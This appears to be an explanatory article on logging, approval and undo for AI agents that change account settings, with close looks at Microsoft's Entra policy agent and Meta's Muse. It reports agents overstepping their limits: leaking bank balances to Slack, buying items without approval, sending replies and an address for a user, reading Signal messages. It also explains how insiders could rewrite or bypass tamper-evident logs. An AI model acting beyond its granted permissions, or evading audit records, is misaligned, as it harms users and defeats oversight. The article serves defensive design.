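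An agent's apology may not explain what caused its mistake. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes Shane Mac, a startup chief executive who had given one Grok Bot agent read-only access to his bank accounts and connected a separate one to his company's Slack. His account balances appeared in a team message. When he demanded an explanation, the bot said "That's on me" and conceded that it had picked the wrong audience. Mac later explained that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names. A log entry containing the requested group and the ID of the group that received the message would have shown the mismatch immediately.

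Neely (2026), a consultant, writes in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an agent's explanation carries little weight in a dispute between companies. The first question, Neely says, is who authorised the transaction, within what limits, and what happened. Many companies that use agents can answer only with a chat log and the agent's own summary.

The agent's explanation is still worth keeping, because the application can't observe why the model made a call. Anthropic reconstructed its incident agent's behaviour from logs of the model's reasoning. The sample service could store the explanation in a field labelled as written by the agent and fill in every other field from the service's own data.

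For the sample service, the safest place to write the entry is inside the transaction that saves the setting, so that either both exist or neither does. A database trigger, which is code that the database runs whenever a record changes, can do this:

1. The application opens a transaction and passes the database the ID of the approved change.
2. The application updates `recovery_email`.
3. The trigger reads the old and new values from the record itself, copies the names and digest from the stored change, and adds the log entry.
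4. The database commits the setting and the log entry together.

The trigger can run with its owner's permissions, so the assistant's database account needs no access to the log and can't add or edit entries. Sam's own edits should go through the same trigger. Otherwise, the log would miss changes people make on the settings page, making an agent's changes harder to undo.

If an agent signs in with Sam's password, though, the trigger will still record Sam.

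### Making alterations show

Whoever can write to the log's storage may be able to change an old entry. An employee might do this to hide a faulty assistant, or an intruder to hide a theft. A hash chain makes such an edit detectable by including in each entry the digest of the one before:

```
digest(n) = SHA-256( contents of entry n, digest(n − 1) )
```

Take three entries. The digests are invented and cut to four characters for readability:

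| Entry | Contents | Digest of the previous entry | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sam` changed `timezone` from Madrid to Lisbon | 0000 | 4f1c |
| 2 | `settings-assistant` changed `security_alerts` from on to off | 4f1c | a93e |
| 3 | `sam` changed `language` from Spanish to Portuguese | a93e | 07bd |

An employee now edits entry 2 so that it names `sam` instead of `settings-assistant`. A verification program recomputes the digests in order:

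1. Entry 1 with 0000 gives 4f1c, which matches.
2. The altered entry 2 with 4f1c gives d250. The stored digest is a93e, so verification fails here.

A more careful employee also replaces a93e with d250 in entry 2. That entry now passes, but entry 3 still contains a93e as the previous digest, so verification fails there. To hide the edit, the employee must also update entry 3, which changes its digest to 5e18, and then recalculate every later entry.

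Someone who controls the whole log can do that easily, because a computer can recalculate a long chain quickly and the rewritten log will pass every check. The usual protection is to copy the latest digest at regular intervals to somewhere the employee can't reach, such as an auditor's system. If the auditor received 07bd last night and the log now has 5e18 in the same place, someone has rewritten it. The auditor never has to see the entries. The copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end, which the log's own checks would miss because the shorter chain is still valid. An employee could still rewrite entries added since the last copy without detection.

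A chain also can't reveal a change that nobody logged. If a database administrator turns off the trigger, edits `recovery_email` directly and turns the trigger back on, the chain stays intact because no entry was ever added for the edit. Two other checks can catch such a change. A jump in the log from version 42 to 44 means an entry is missing. If the administrator didn't change the version number, the edit would still show up as a mismatch between the field's current value and the new value in its latest log entry. Neither check would catch an administrator who leaves the version number alone and later restores the old value by hand.

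A valid chain also does not guarantee that the entries are true. If the service mistook a thief for Sam, the chain will preserve the wrong name.

### Undo as a second write

Undoing a settings change means making another change that writes the old value back. It should not erase the first entry or return the version to 41. If Sam decides three days later that the work address was a mistake, the log gains a new entry:

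```
entry:          1102
time:           2026-12-08 18:20:41 UTC
record:         settings/sam, version 42 → 43
field:          recovery_email
old_value:      sam@work.example
new_value:      sam@home.example
changed_by:     sam
approved_by:    sam, fresh sign-in at 18:20
reverts:        1087
result:         SAVED
```

Both entries stay in the log because the work address was the recovery address for three days. If someone used it to reset the password on 7 December, an investigator needs to know it was the recovery address that day.

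An undo has to go through the same checks as any other write. A "Revert changes" button next to each completed action, as Cloudscape recommends, is enough for `marketing_email`. A one-tap undo would be dangerous for `recovery_email`. If Sam replaced the old address because a stranger had got into that mailbox, the stranger could use the button on Sam's unlocked laptop to restore it. An undo that adds protection, such as turning `security_alerts` back on, can have looser checks.

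Undoing an agent's change is harder when a person has edited the field since. Suppose the agent replaced Sam's home address with the work address on 5 December, and Sam replaced that with a sister's address on 12 December. If someone reverses the agent's change on 20 December by restoring the home address without checking the current value, they overwrite Sam's later choice.

The obvious precaution is to compare the current value with the one the agent saved, and stop if they differ. That works for an address but often fails for a setting that is only on or off. Suppose the agent turns `marketing_email` off, Sam turns it on again, and a month later Sam gets tired of the advertising and turns it off. The value is the one the agent saved, but it is now Sam's own choice. The software therefore has to look for later entries on the same field:

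```
undo(entry):
    later = saved entries for the same record and field, after this one
    if later is empty:
        propose the change: entry.new_value → entry.old_value
    else:
        show the user the old value, the agent's value and the current value
        let the user choose
```

When a faulty agent has changed many records, the service can use the same rule to sort them. If the agent altered the recovery addresses of 300 people, the service finds those entries by the agent's name and restores the addresses that nobody has changed since. If 12 people have already corrected theirs, the service leaves those alone and asks the owners. When changing one field also changes another, such as `data_sharing` turning on `marketing_email`, both entries should carry the ID of the same approved change so that the software can offer to reverse them together.

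Restoring a whole backup undoes much more than a single change. The Replit guide that The Stack quotes warned that a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent. That was worthwhile for Lemkin, whose data was gone. But using a rollback to fix one wrong setting in a service with many users would also reverse every change that anyone else had made since the checkpoint. If the log is in the same database, a rollback can also remove the log's recent entries, so the service should keep a copy of the log elsewhere.

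### Effects that no undo can recall

Restoring an old value doesn't recall what happened in the meantime, but the service can limit some of the harm:

| Setting that the agent changed | What the undo restores | What may remain | What the service can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `marketing_email` to off | Future advertising | A missed offer | Usually nothing |
| `security_alerts` to off | Future warnings | Sign-ins that Sam never heard about | Find sign-ins from new devices in that period and warn Sam late |
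| `recovery_email` to a stranger's address | The owner's address | A password that the stranger has reset | Cancel reset links, end every session and ask the owner to sign in again |
| `data_sharing` to on | The block on future sharing | Copies held by other companies | Name the recipients and ask them to delete the data |

The times in the log make the late warning possible. If `security_alerts` was off from 5 to 26 December, the service can tell which sign-ins to review. For `data_sharing`, the service also needs a record of what it sent, to which company and when, so that it can identify which companies to contact.

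In a case from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, a user identified as Vo disconnected Google from a personal assistant called Instinct. Instinct had stored copies of earlier emails for searching, and it used them after the disconnection. Nobody confirmed that it still had access to the Gmail account, and the last stored email reportedly predated the disconnection. Disconnecting Google may have worked as designed without doing what Vo expected.

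When a service can't reverse an effect, it can sometimes compensate for it, and UT Austin's receipt can record that plan alongside the rollback. Mint describes a woman whose assistant booked a restaurant for an evening when she already had plans. The assistant cancelled the booking and asked the restaurant to waive its $50-a-head no-show fee, and the restaurant agreed. The assistant also bought her a bikini that she says she never approved, and she could not cancel that order. Compensation often depends on someone else's goodwill, so the approval request should not describe a change as reversible just because the software can restore the value.

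### Legal duties to keep such logs

The EU rules on logs for AI systems and the US rules on audit trails for drug and device records do not cover an ordinary settings page. The EU's AI Act applies its logging duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The sample service's assistant changes one person's notification and recovery settings, so it almost certainly falls outside both lists.

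Three articles of the Act matter here:

- The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on the market, and let people monitor its operation.
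- Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply such systems, to keep the automatic logs under their control. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions that are providers keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires.
- Article 26 places a parallel duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Flux Point Studios, a vendor of record-keeping software, quotes the same minimum of six months.

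These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the timetable. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that people get this wrong because an EU law can be "in force" while some of its obligations are not yet "applicable", and a regulator can enforce only the applicable ones.

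A system that reaches the market before its date falls under these rules only if its provider later makes significant changes to its design. An older recruitment tool could therefore run for years without the Act requiring it to keep logs. Systems for public authorities face a stricter rule.

The Act's text would also permit log entries much less detailed than entry 1087. Article 12 sets out what the logs are for but doesn't require them to record a changed setting's old value, an approver or a digest. The six-month minimum may be too short. If an agent turns off `security_alerts` in January and a stranger signs in during August, a service that kept its logs for only six months will have deleted the entry that explains why no warning went out.

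The US rule is narrower in subject and more specific about changes. Section 11.10(e) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including records for drugs and medical devices. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that "independently record the date and time of operator entries and actions" that create, modify or delete those records. A change must not obscure the earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and make it available to the FDA.

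A drug manufacturer's agent could fall under this rule if it changed the acceptable temperature range stored in a required production record. Overwriting the old range would breach the rule, and so would keeping the trail only in the agent's chat, which is neither secure nor independent. The rule dates from 1997 and mentions operators, not agents, so a careful company would log an agent's write at least as fully as an employee's. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it intended to use discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement, but companies still had to follow the underlying rules on drug and device records.

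### When the log itself is personal data

The log keeps old values so that changes can be undone, but these are often things their owner wanted to leave behind. Sam's log might hold a former employer's address, a former partner's address and the date each stopped being trusted. Refused requests can add the addresses of people who have never used the service. Anyone who steals the log gets past information that is no longer on the settings page.

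A service can't keep every old value forever just because it might be useful. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep only the personal data its purpose requires, and only for as long as necessary. People can also ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions such as a legal duty to keep it. The six-month minimum retention period in Article 19 of the AI Act yields to data protection law.

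A hash chain makes erasure harder. If the service deletes `sam@home.example` from entry 1087, the contents no longer produce the stored digest and verification fails, as if someone had tampered with the log. The service can avoid this by keeping the address outside the chain:

1. It stores the old address in a separate table with a long random number, called a salt.
2. It computes a digest of the salt and the address together, and puts only that digest in the log entry.
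3. When the time comes to erase the address, it deletes the address and the salt from the separate table.
4. The log entry hasn't changed, so the chain still verifies.

Without the salt, a thief could guess what a digest stands for by computing the digest of each address in a list of emails and looking for a match. An on-or-off setting would take at most two guesses. The digest of the approved change also needs a salt because it covers the address too. It is less certain whether a regulator would treat the leftover digests as anonymous.

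Once the service erases the old address, it can no longer restore it. The sample service could keep old values for a year, say, and the names, times and results for longer, so that an investigator could still trace a faulty agent after the addresses were gone. A regulated drug manufacturer can't do this with its required records, because the US rule requires it to keep the old value for as long as the record exists.

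## Two products examined: Microsoft's sign-in policy agent and Meta's Muse

Microsoft and Meta have each released an agent that combines approval, limits on what it can write and a record of its changes. Microsoft's agent maintains a company's sign-in rules in Entra. Meta's Muse is a personal assistant that Meta tested on its staff under the name Hatch. Almost all public information about how these controls work comes from the two companies' own documentation.

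### How Microsoft's agent changes an existing rule

Entra applies Conditional Access policies each time someone signs in. A policy might require a second proof of identity or a company-managed device. Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent runs every 24 hours and looks for people, applications and other AI agents that no suitable policy covers. It also looks for overlapping policies that it could merge.

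Suppose eight people join a company on Monday, and the policy that requires a second proof doesn't cover them. Going by Microsoft's *Review and apply suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, the change would happen roughly like this:

1. On its next run, the agent finds the eight people and checks that it hasn't already made the same suggestion.
2. It suggests adding them to the existing policy, which stays as it was for now.
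3. If the company has set up notifications, a message about the suggestion goes to chosen administrators in the chat service Teams. They can't approve it there, and have to open Entra's administration site.
4. An administrator reads the agent's reasons and a list of what would change. The site also shows the text of the whole policy with the changes highlighted, and offers a file of the people affected.
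5. The administrator selects "Apply suggestion", and the policy now covers the eight. The administrator could instead hide the suggestion for 14 days or mark it as reviewed without applying it.

The administrator decides at step 5, and Microsoft states that the agent changes no existing policy without an administrator's explicit approval. The approval screen is much better than one that only asks "Allow this action?", because it highlights the exact change. The agent's summary of its reasoning is less reliable than the highlighted text. Large changes are also harder to check. When the agent's wider search finds more than 100 people without a second sign-in step, it shows the administrator only a sample and the total.

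One qualified administrator is enough to approve a change. Staff with read-only roles can see the suggestions but can't act on them. Microsoft's instructions don't cover what happens if a colleague edits the policy between the suggestion and the approval. That interval could be long if someone has hidden the suggestion for two weeks. A preview feature partly addresses this by running the agent again soon after someone edits an active policy, though at most once every few hours.

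The agent's own permissions are its tightest limit. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists 11 permissions for the agent's identity, and ten only let it read data. The other, `Policy.Create.ConditionalAccessRO`, evidently lets it create policies in report-only mode. In that mode, Entra records what a policy would have done at each sign-in but doesn't enforce it. If the agent misreads its instructions, the worst it can do with these permissions is create a policy that doesn't yet block or admit anyone.

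None of the 11 permissions would let the agent edit an active policy, so "Apply suggestion" probably uses the administrator's own rights. Microsoft confirms that a related product, the Access Review Agent, works this way. It saves its recommendations under its own identity, but the final decision uses the reviewer's. If the Conditional Access agent does the same, its approval gate doesn't depend on the model.

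Administrators can also give the agent standing instructions, such as to ignore a group called "Guests". Microsoft suggests this for companies that don't want to pay for repeated suggestions about guest accounts. But the instruction stays in effect after the reason for it has gone, and the agent won't report a real gap in that group. Anyone who can edit the instructions can therefore hide accounts from the agent, so changes to the instructions deserve as much care as changes to a policy.

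### Trying out a new rule before enforcing it

When the agent finds that no existing policy fits, it can propose a new one. Microsoft originally let it create such policies in report-only mode without asking, unless an administrator changed the setting. By June 2026 the default had reversed. According to the settings page, the agent now can't create even a report-only policy unless an administrator allows it. Without that permission, an administrator first approves creating the report-only policy and later decides whether to turn it on. Other Microsoft pages still describe the agent creating these policies itself, so a company would need to check its own setting.

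The old default was defensible because a report-only policy collects data from the first night, so an administrator reviewing it can already see what it would have blocked. The new default is more cautious, but it adds to approval fatigue by requiring approval for a low-risk step. Report-only mode can still have side effects. Microsoft warns that a report-only policy requiring a compliant device may repeatedly ask people on Macs, iPhones and Android phones to choose a security certificate.

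Turning on a policy for everyone at once can lock out a whole company. Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent phased rollout* describes how the agent can suggest a phased rollout for a report-only policy that applies to all users. The agent sorts the company's groups into five phases, starting with small groups that it predicts the policy will affect least, based on each group's size and activity and on how earlier policies affected its members. An administrator can move groups between phases and must accept the plan before the rollout starts.

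Entra then copies the policy and enforces the copy for the groups in the first phase. The original stays in report-only mode and keeps collecting data on everyone else. The agent only recommends the next step. An administrator moves the rollout from one phase to the next, and can pause it, go back a phase or apply the rule to everybody. If someone changes what the policy requires partway through, Entra cancels the rollout, so the last group can't receive a different rule from the one tested on the first.

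The software makes one decision without waiting for a person. If the new policy blocks more than 10% of sign-ins in any phase, the software stops the rollout and returns the enforced copy to report-only mode. This is a sensible step to automate because it restores the protection the company had before.

A serious fault can still produce a low failure rate. Suppose a phase has 2,000 sign-ins, and 150 of them come from shared warehouse tablets that can't give a second proof of identity. If those 150 fail, the failure rate is only 7.5%, but nobody in the warehouse can work. The rate can also overstate the harm, because some of the blocked sign-ins may come from intruders the rule is meant to stop.

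Phased rollout also covers only new restrictions. If an administrator approves a merger of two active policies and the merged policy has a gap, the change takes effect immediately. The 10% limit would not help even if it applied, because a rule that is too loose blocks nobody.

### Approving through a ServiceNow ticket

Some companies already handle all such decisions as change requests in ServiceNow. If a preview feature is turned on, the agent opens a request for each new suggestion and includes the type of policy, the people affected and the reason. It then monitors the request and can make the change automatically once someone approves it. Microsoft says this keeps every policy update ready for an audit.

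This moves the decision to whoever can approve requests in ServiceNow. That person may not have an Entra role, so a company has to check that its two lists of approvers match. The ticket may also omit the highlighted policy text that Entra shows.

It is also unclear, even from the settings page, whose rights the agent uses to make the change. After an approval in ServiceNow, its 11 permissions would let it create a report-only policy but not edit an active one, and there is no administrator at the Entra screen whose rights it could use. A company could find out by approving a harmless edit in a test environment and checking which account appears in the log.

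### Whose name the Entra log shows

When Microsoft first released the agent, it ran as the user who turned it on. According to Microsoft's March 2026 documentation, the "Initiated by" field in Entra's audit log shows the user who started the agent for any activity by the agent. If Dana turned the agent on last year and it creates a report-only policy at 2:10 a.m. while Dana is asleep, the log names Dana as the initiator.

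Entra also tags every policy that the agent created or modified with the agent's name, which gives an investigator a second clue. But the tag applies to the policy as a whole, so if Dana later edits that policy by hand, the log has her name on both the agent's change and her own, and the tag doesn't show which is which.

Running the agent under a person's account also caused practical problems. Many companies grant administrator rights for a few hours at a time, and the agent could fail once Dana's rights had expired. Microsoft therefore advised setting it up with an account that has permanent rights, which careful companies try to avoid.

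New installations now run under the agent's own identity. In simplified form, the two arrangements would produce these entries:

```
Runs as Dana             02:10   initiated by: dana               new report-only policy
Runs as itself           02:10   initiated by: policy agent       new report-only policy
```

An older installation keeps running under a person's name until a Security Administrator switches it, and nobody can switch it back. The same log field may therefore mean different things at two companies that use the product. The switch also limits the agent to the permissions on Microsoft's list, whereas an agent running under a person's name may have far more.

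The approver can be harder to trace. However, when an administrator approves a suggestion to add people to a policy, Entra creates a new group for those people and makes the administrator its owner. This helps show who approved the change, but the administrator might not expect to become the owner, a role that normally allows them to change the group's membership.

A company that removes the agent keeps its policies but loses the agent's activity history and suggestions. The audit log would still show when a policy changed, but the reasons the administrator read before approving the change would be gone unless someone had copied them elsewhere.

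### How Muse gets permission

Muse works in other companies' services, so Meta can't rely on those services to hold a change for approval. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate virtual machine for each user, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser. A second program, Sentinel, runs on the same machine, and Meta says it is separate from Muse at the system level. Muse's actions reach the internet only if Sentinel allows them.

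For each action that Muse proposes, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. SiliconANGLE adds that Sentinel first looks for a permission that already covers the action. Suppose Sam asks Muse to stop the sample service's marketing emails. On these descriptions, the change would go as follows:

1. Muse opens the service's settings page in its browser and signs in with Sam's stored password, which the model can use but not see.
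2. Muse tries to turn off `marketing_email`. Sentinel checks whether Sam has already given a permission that covers this.
3. If not, Sam sees what Muse is about to do and can refuse it, allow it this time or allow it for longer.
4. If Sam agrees, the request goes out and the service saves the new value.
5. Muse's record shows the action and the permission behind it. The service's own log names only Sam, because Muse signed in as Sam.

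This is the right place for an approval check, because nothing Muse writes can override a program that controls the connection. However, Meta also calls Sentinel an agent, so it may rely partly on a language model that can make mistakes. Meta gives emails and purchases as examples of actions that need approval, but doesn't mention changes to account settings. It may also be unclear which setting a click on a web page changes.

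Users set permissions separately for reading and writing, so Sam can let Muse read email without letting it send any. Axios reports that a permission can cover a single task, service or transaction, or last for a set time. Meta says in its guide for British users that purchases need approval every time, whatever else the user has allowed. Muse can't access other apps until the user connects them, but Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user's accounts are already linked.

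Meta's executives told Axios that Muse lets lower-risk actions go ahead once the user has authorised them, to limit approval fatigue. The user can also choose how often Muse asks for approval.

Meta says Muse also ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox. If software filters out those messages before the model reads them, that would block the route by which Hatch may have changed an employee's password.

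### The keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* uses the screenshots he posted to reconstruct one sale, of a Logitech keyboard listed for 15 Canadian dollars. In the chat, the seller's side gave a buyer the pickup location, and the buyer agreed to come between 8 and 10 p.m.

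The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating. Muse then sent an apology from Robb's account and only afterwards told Robb what had happened, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*.

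Robb first said he had never approved any of this, but when he went through the records with Meta's staff, he found that he had. During setup, Muse had asked for permission to message Marketplace buyers, either once or permanently, and he had chosen "Allow Always". The message template contained the pickup address he had entered himself. In the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, he told the Associated Press that he had expected Muse to check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

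Mint reports that Meta's review found no breach of its privacy controls and that the company said it would make the permission prompt clearer. On another of Robb's listings, Muse had suggested that he would take $100 less than his minimum, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

Meta's defence is technically correct, but the permission restricted little. Robb had approved sending messages, and the agent could use a message to accept an offer, reveal an address or claim that someone was at home. Meta tells users that each yes covers only what they approved, which is true here only if they understand "send messages" to include everything the agent can do by message. The rule that purchases always need approval didn't help, because Robb was selling.

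A clearer prompt would help, but the user would still have to foresee every use of a broad permission. Meta could instead split the permission, so that Muse can answer questions about a keyboard freely but has to ask before it agrees to a price, time or place. Sentinel would then have to recognise an agreement in ordinary text, which is harder than checking a recipient and would sometimes fail. A home address is easier to detect because software can search outgoing messages for the exact text.

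Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to any pickup, and its reply agreed to do so. The real fix was to withdraw the permission, which he later did by disconnecting Muse from most of his apps. He also suggested that automatic replies be labeled "Sent By Muse". The buyer could not reliably tell which messages came from a person, so Robb's account had the same problem as a log that records an agent's actions under a user's identity.

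### The two sets of controls side by side

| | Microsoft's Entra agent | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | An administrator with the right role, or whoever approves the ticket in ServiceNow | The user, or Sentinel alone when an earlier permission covers the action. The user approves every purchase |
| Trial period | Report-only mode for new policies, then up to five phases if a policy applies to everyone. Edits to existing policies take effect on approval | The user can watch Muse in its browser and take over, but its actions are real from the start |
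| Limits on the write | Under its own identity, the agent can create only report-only policies | Separate permissions to read and to write, which the user can limit by task or time. A permission to send messages leaves their content open |
| Attribution | The agent's identity on new installations, and the person who started it on older ones. The policy carries the agent's tag | Muse's record lists its actions and the user's permissions. Other services and other people see the user |
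| Undo | Go back a phase or return to report-only mode. Removing the agent leaves its policies in place | Withdraw a permission or disconnect an app. Nobody can recall a message that has gone out |

Microsoft's controls are stricter mainly because Microsoft owns the service that stores the policies. It can offer a trial mode and a narrow credential, and the approver is a trained administrator who reviews a few suggestions a day at most. Meta has to handle nearly any task on nearly any website, for people who may never have thought about permissions. Purchases have a partial substitute for undo, because Stripe's payment service Link covers eligible purchases made through Muse with free returns and protection against damage or loss.

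### Tests of the two agents

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), Bono, Cheng and Lozano, all Microsoft staff, randomly assigned 162 identity administrators to work with or without Microsoft's agent on four tasks: merging policies, finding missing protections, planning a phased rollout and matching users to policies. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate, and they took 43% less time for the same accuracy. The gains were largest on the most demanding tasks, such as finding missing protections.

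The trial is good evidence that the agent's suggestions are useful, but the approval step depends on whether administrators notice the wrong ones. An administrator who accepted every suggestion would also have done well in the trial if most of them were right. Nobody outside Microsoft appears to have published a test of the agent, with or without planted errors.

Outside tests of Muse have mostly examined what it reads rather than what it changes. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* summarises a November 2026 Reuters report on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on the encrypted messaging app Signal, although she had given it no access to other apps.

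Reuters journalists reproduced this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute. On Android phones, Muse read the messages using the notification access it had received during setup. On Macs, it used screenshots and accessibility tools. iPhones blocked it, and Apple closed the gap with an update that week.

As in the keyboard sale, one early permission covered much more than the user had in mind. Sentinel may not have been able to help, because it checks what leaves Muse's machine, and these messages were coming in from the user's own phone or computer.

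Meta called Reuters' examples isolated cases. Its spokesman said that many of the problems employees described came from the model making things up, not from failures of access control, and that Meta had fixed them. The problems included reports of purchases that had never happened and bank balances that belonged to somebody else. Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had shown people other users' data or made the figures up. Meta could settle each case from the record of what Muse did, as long as software, not the model, wrote that record.
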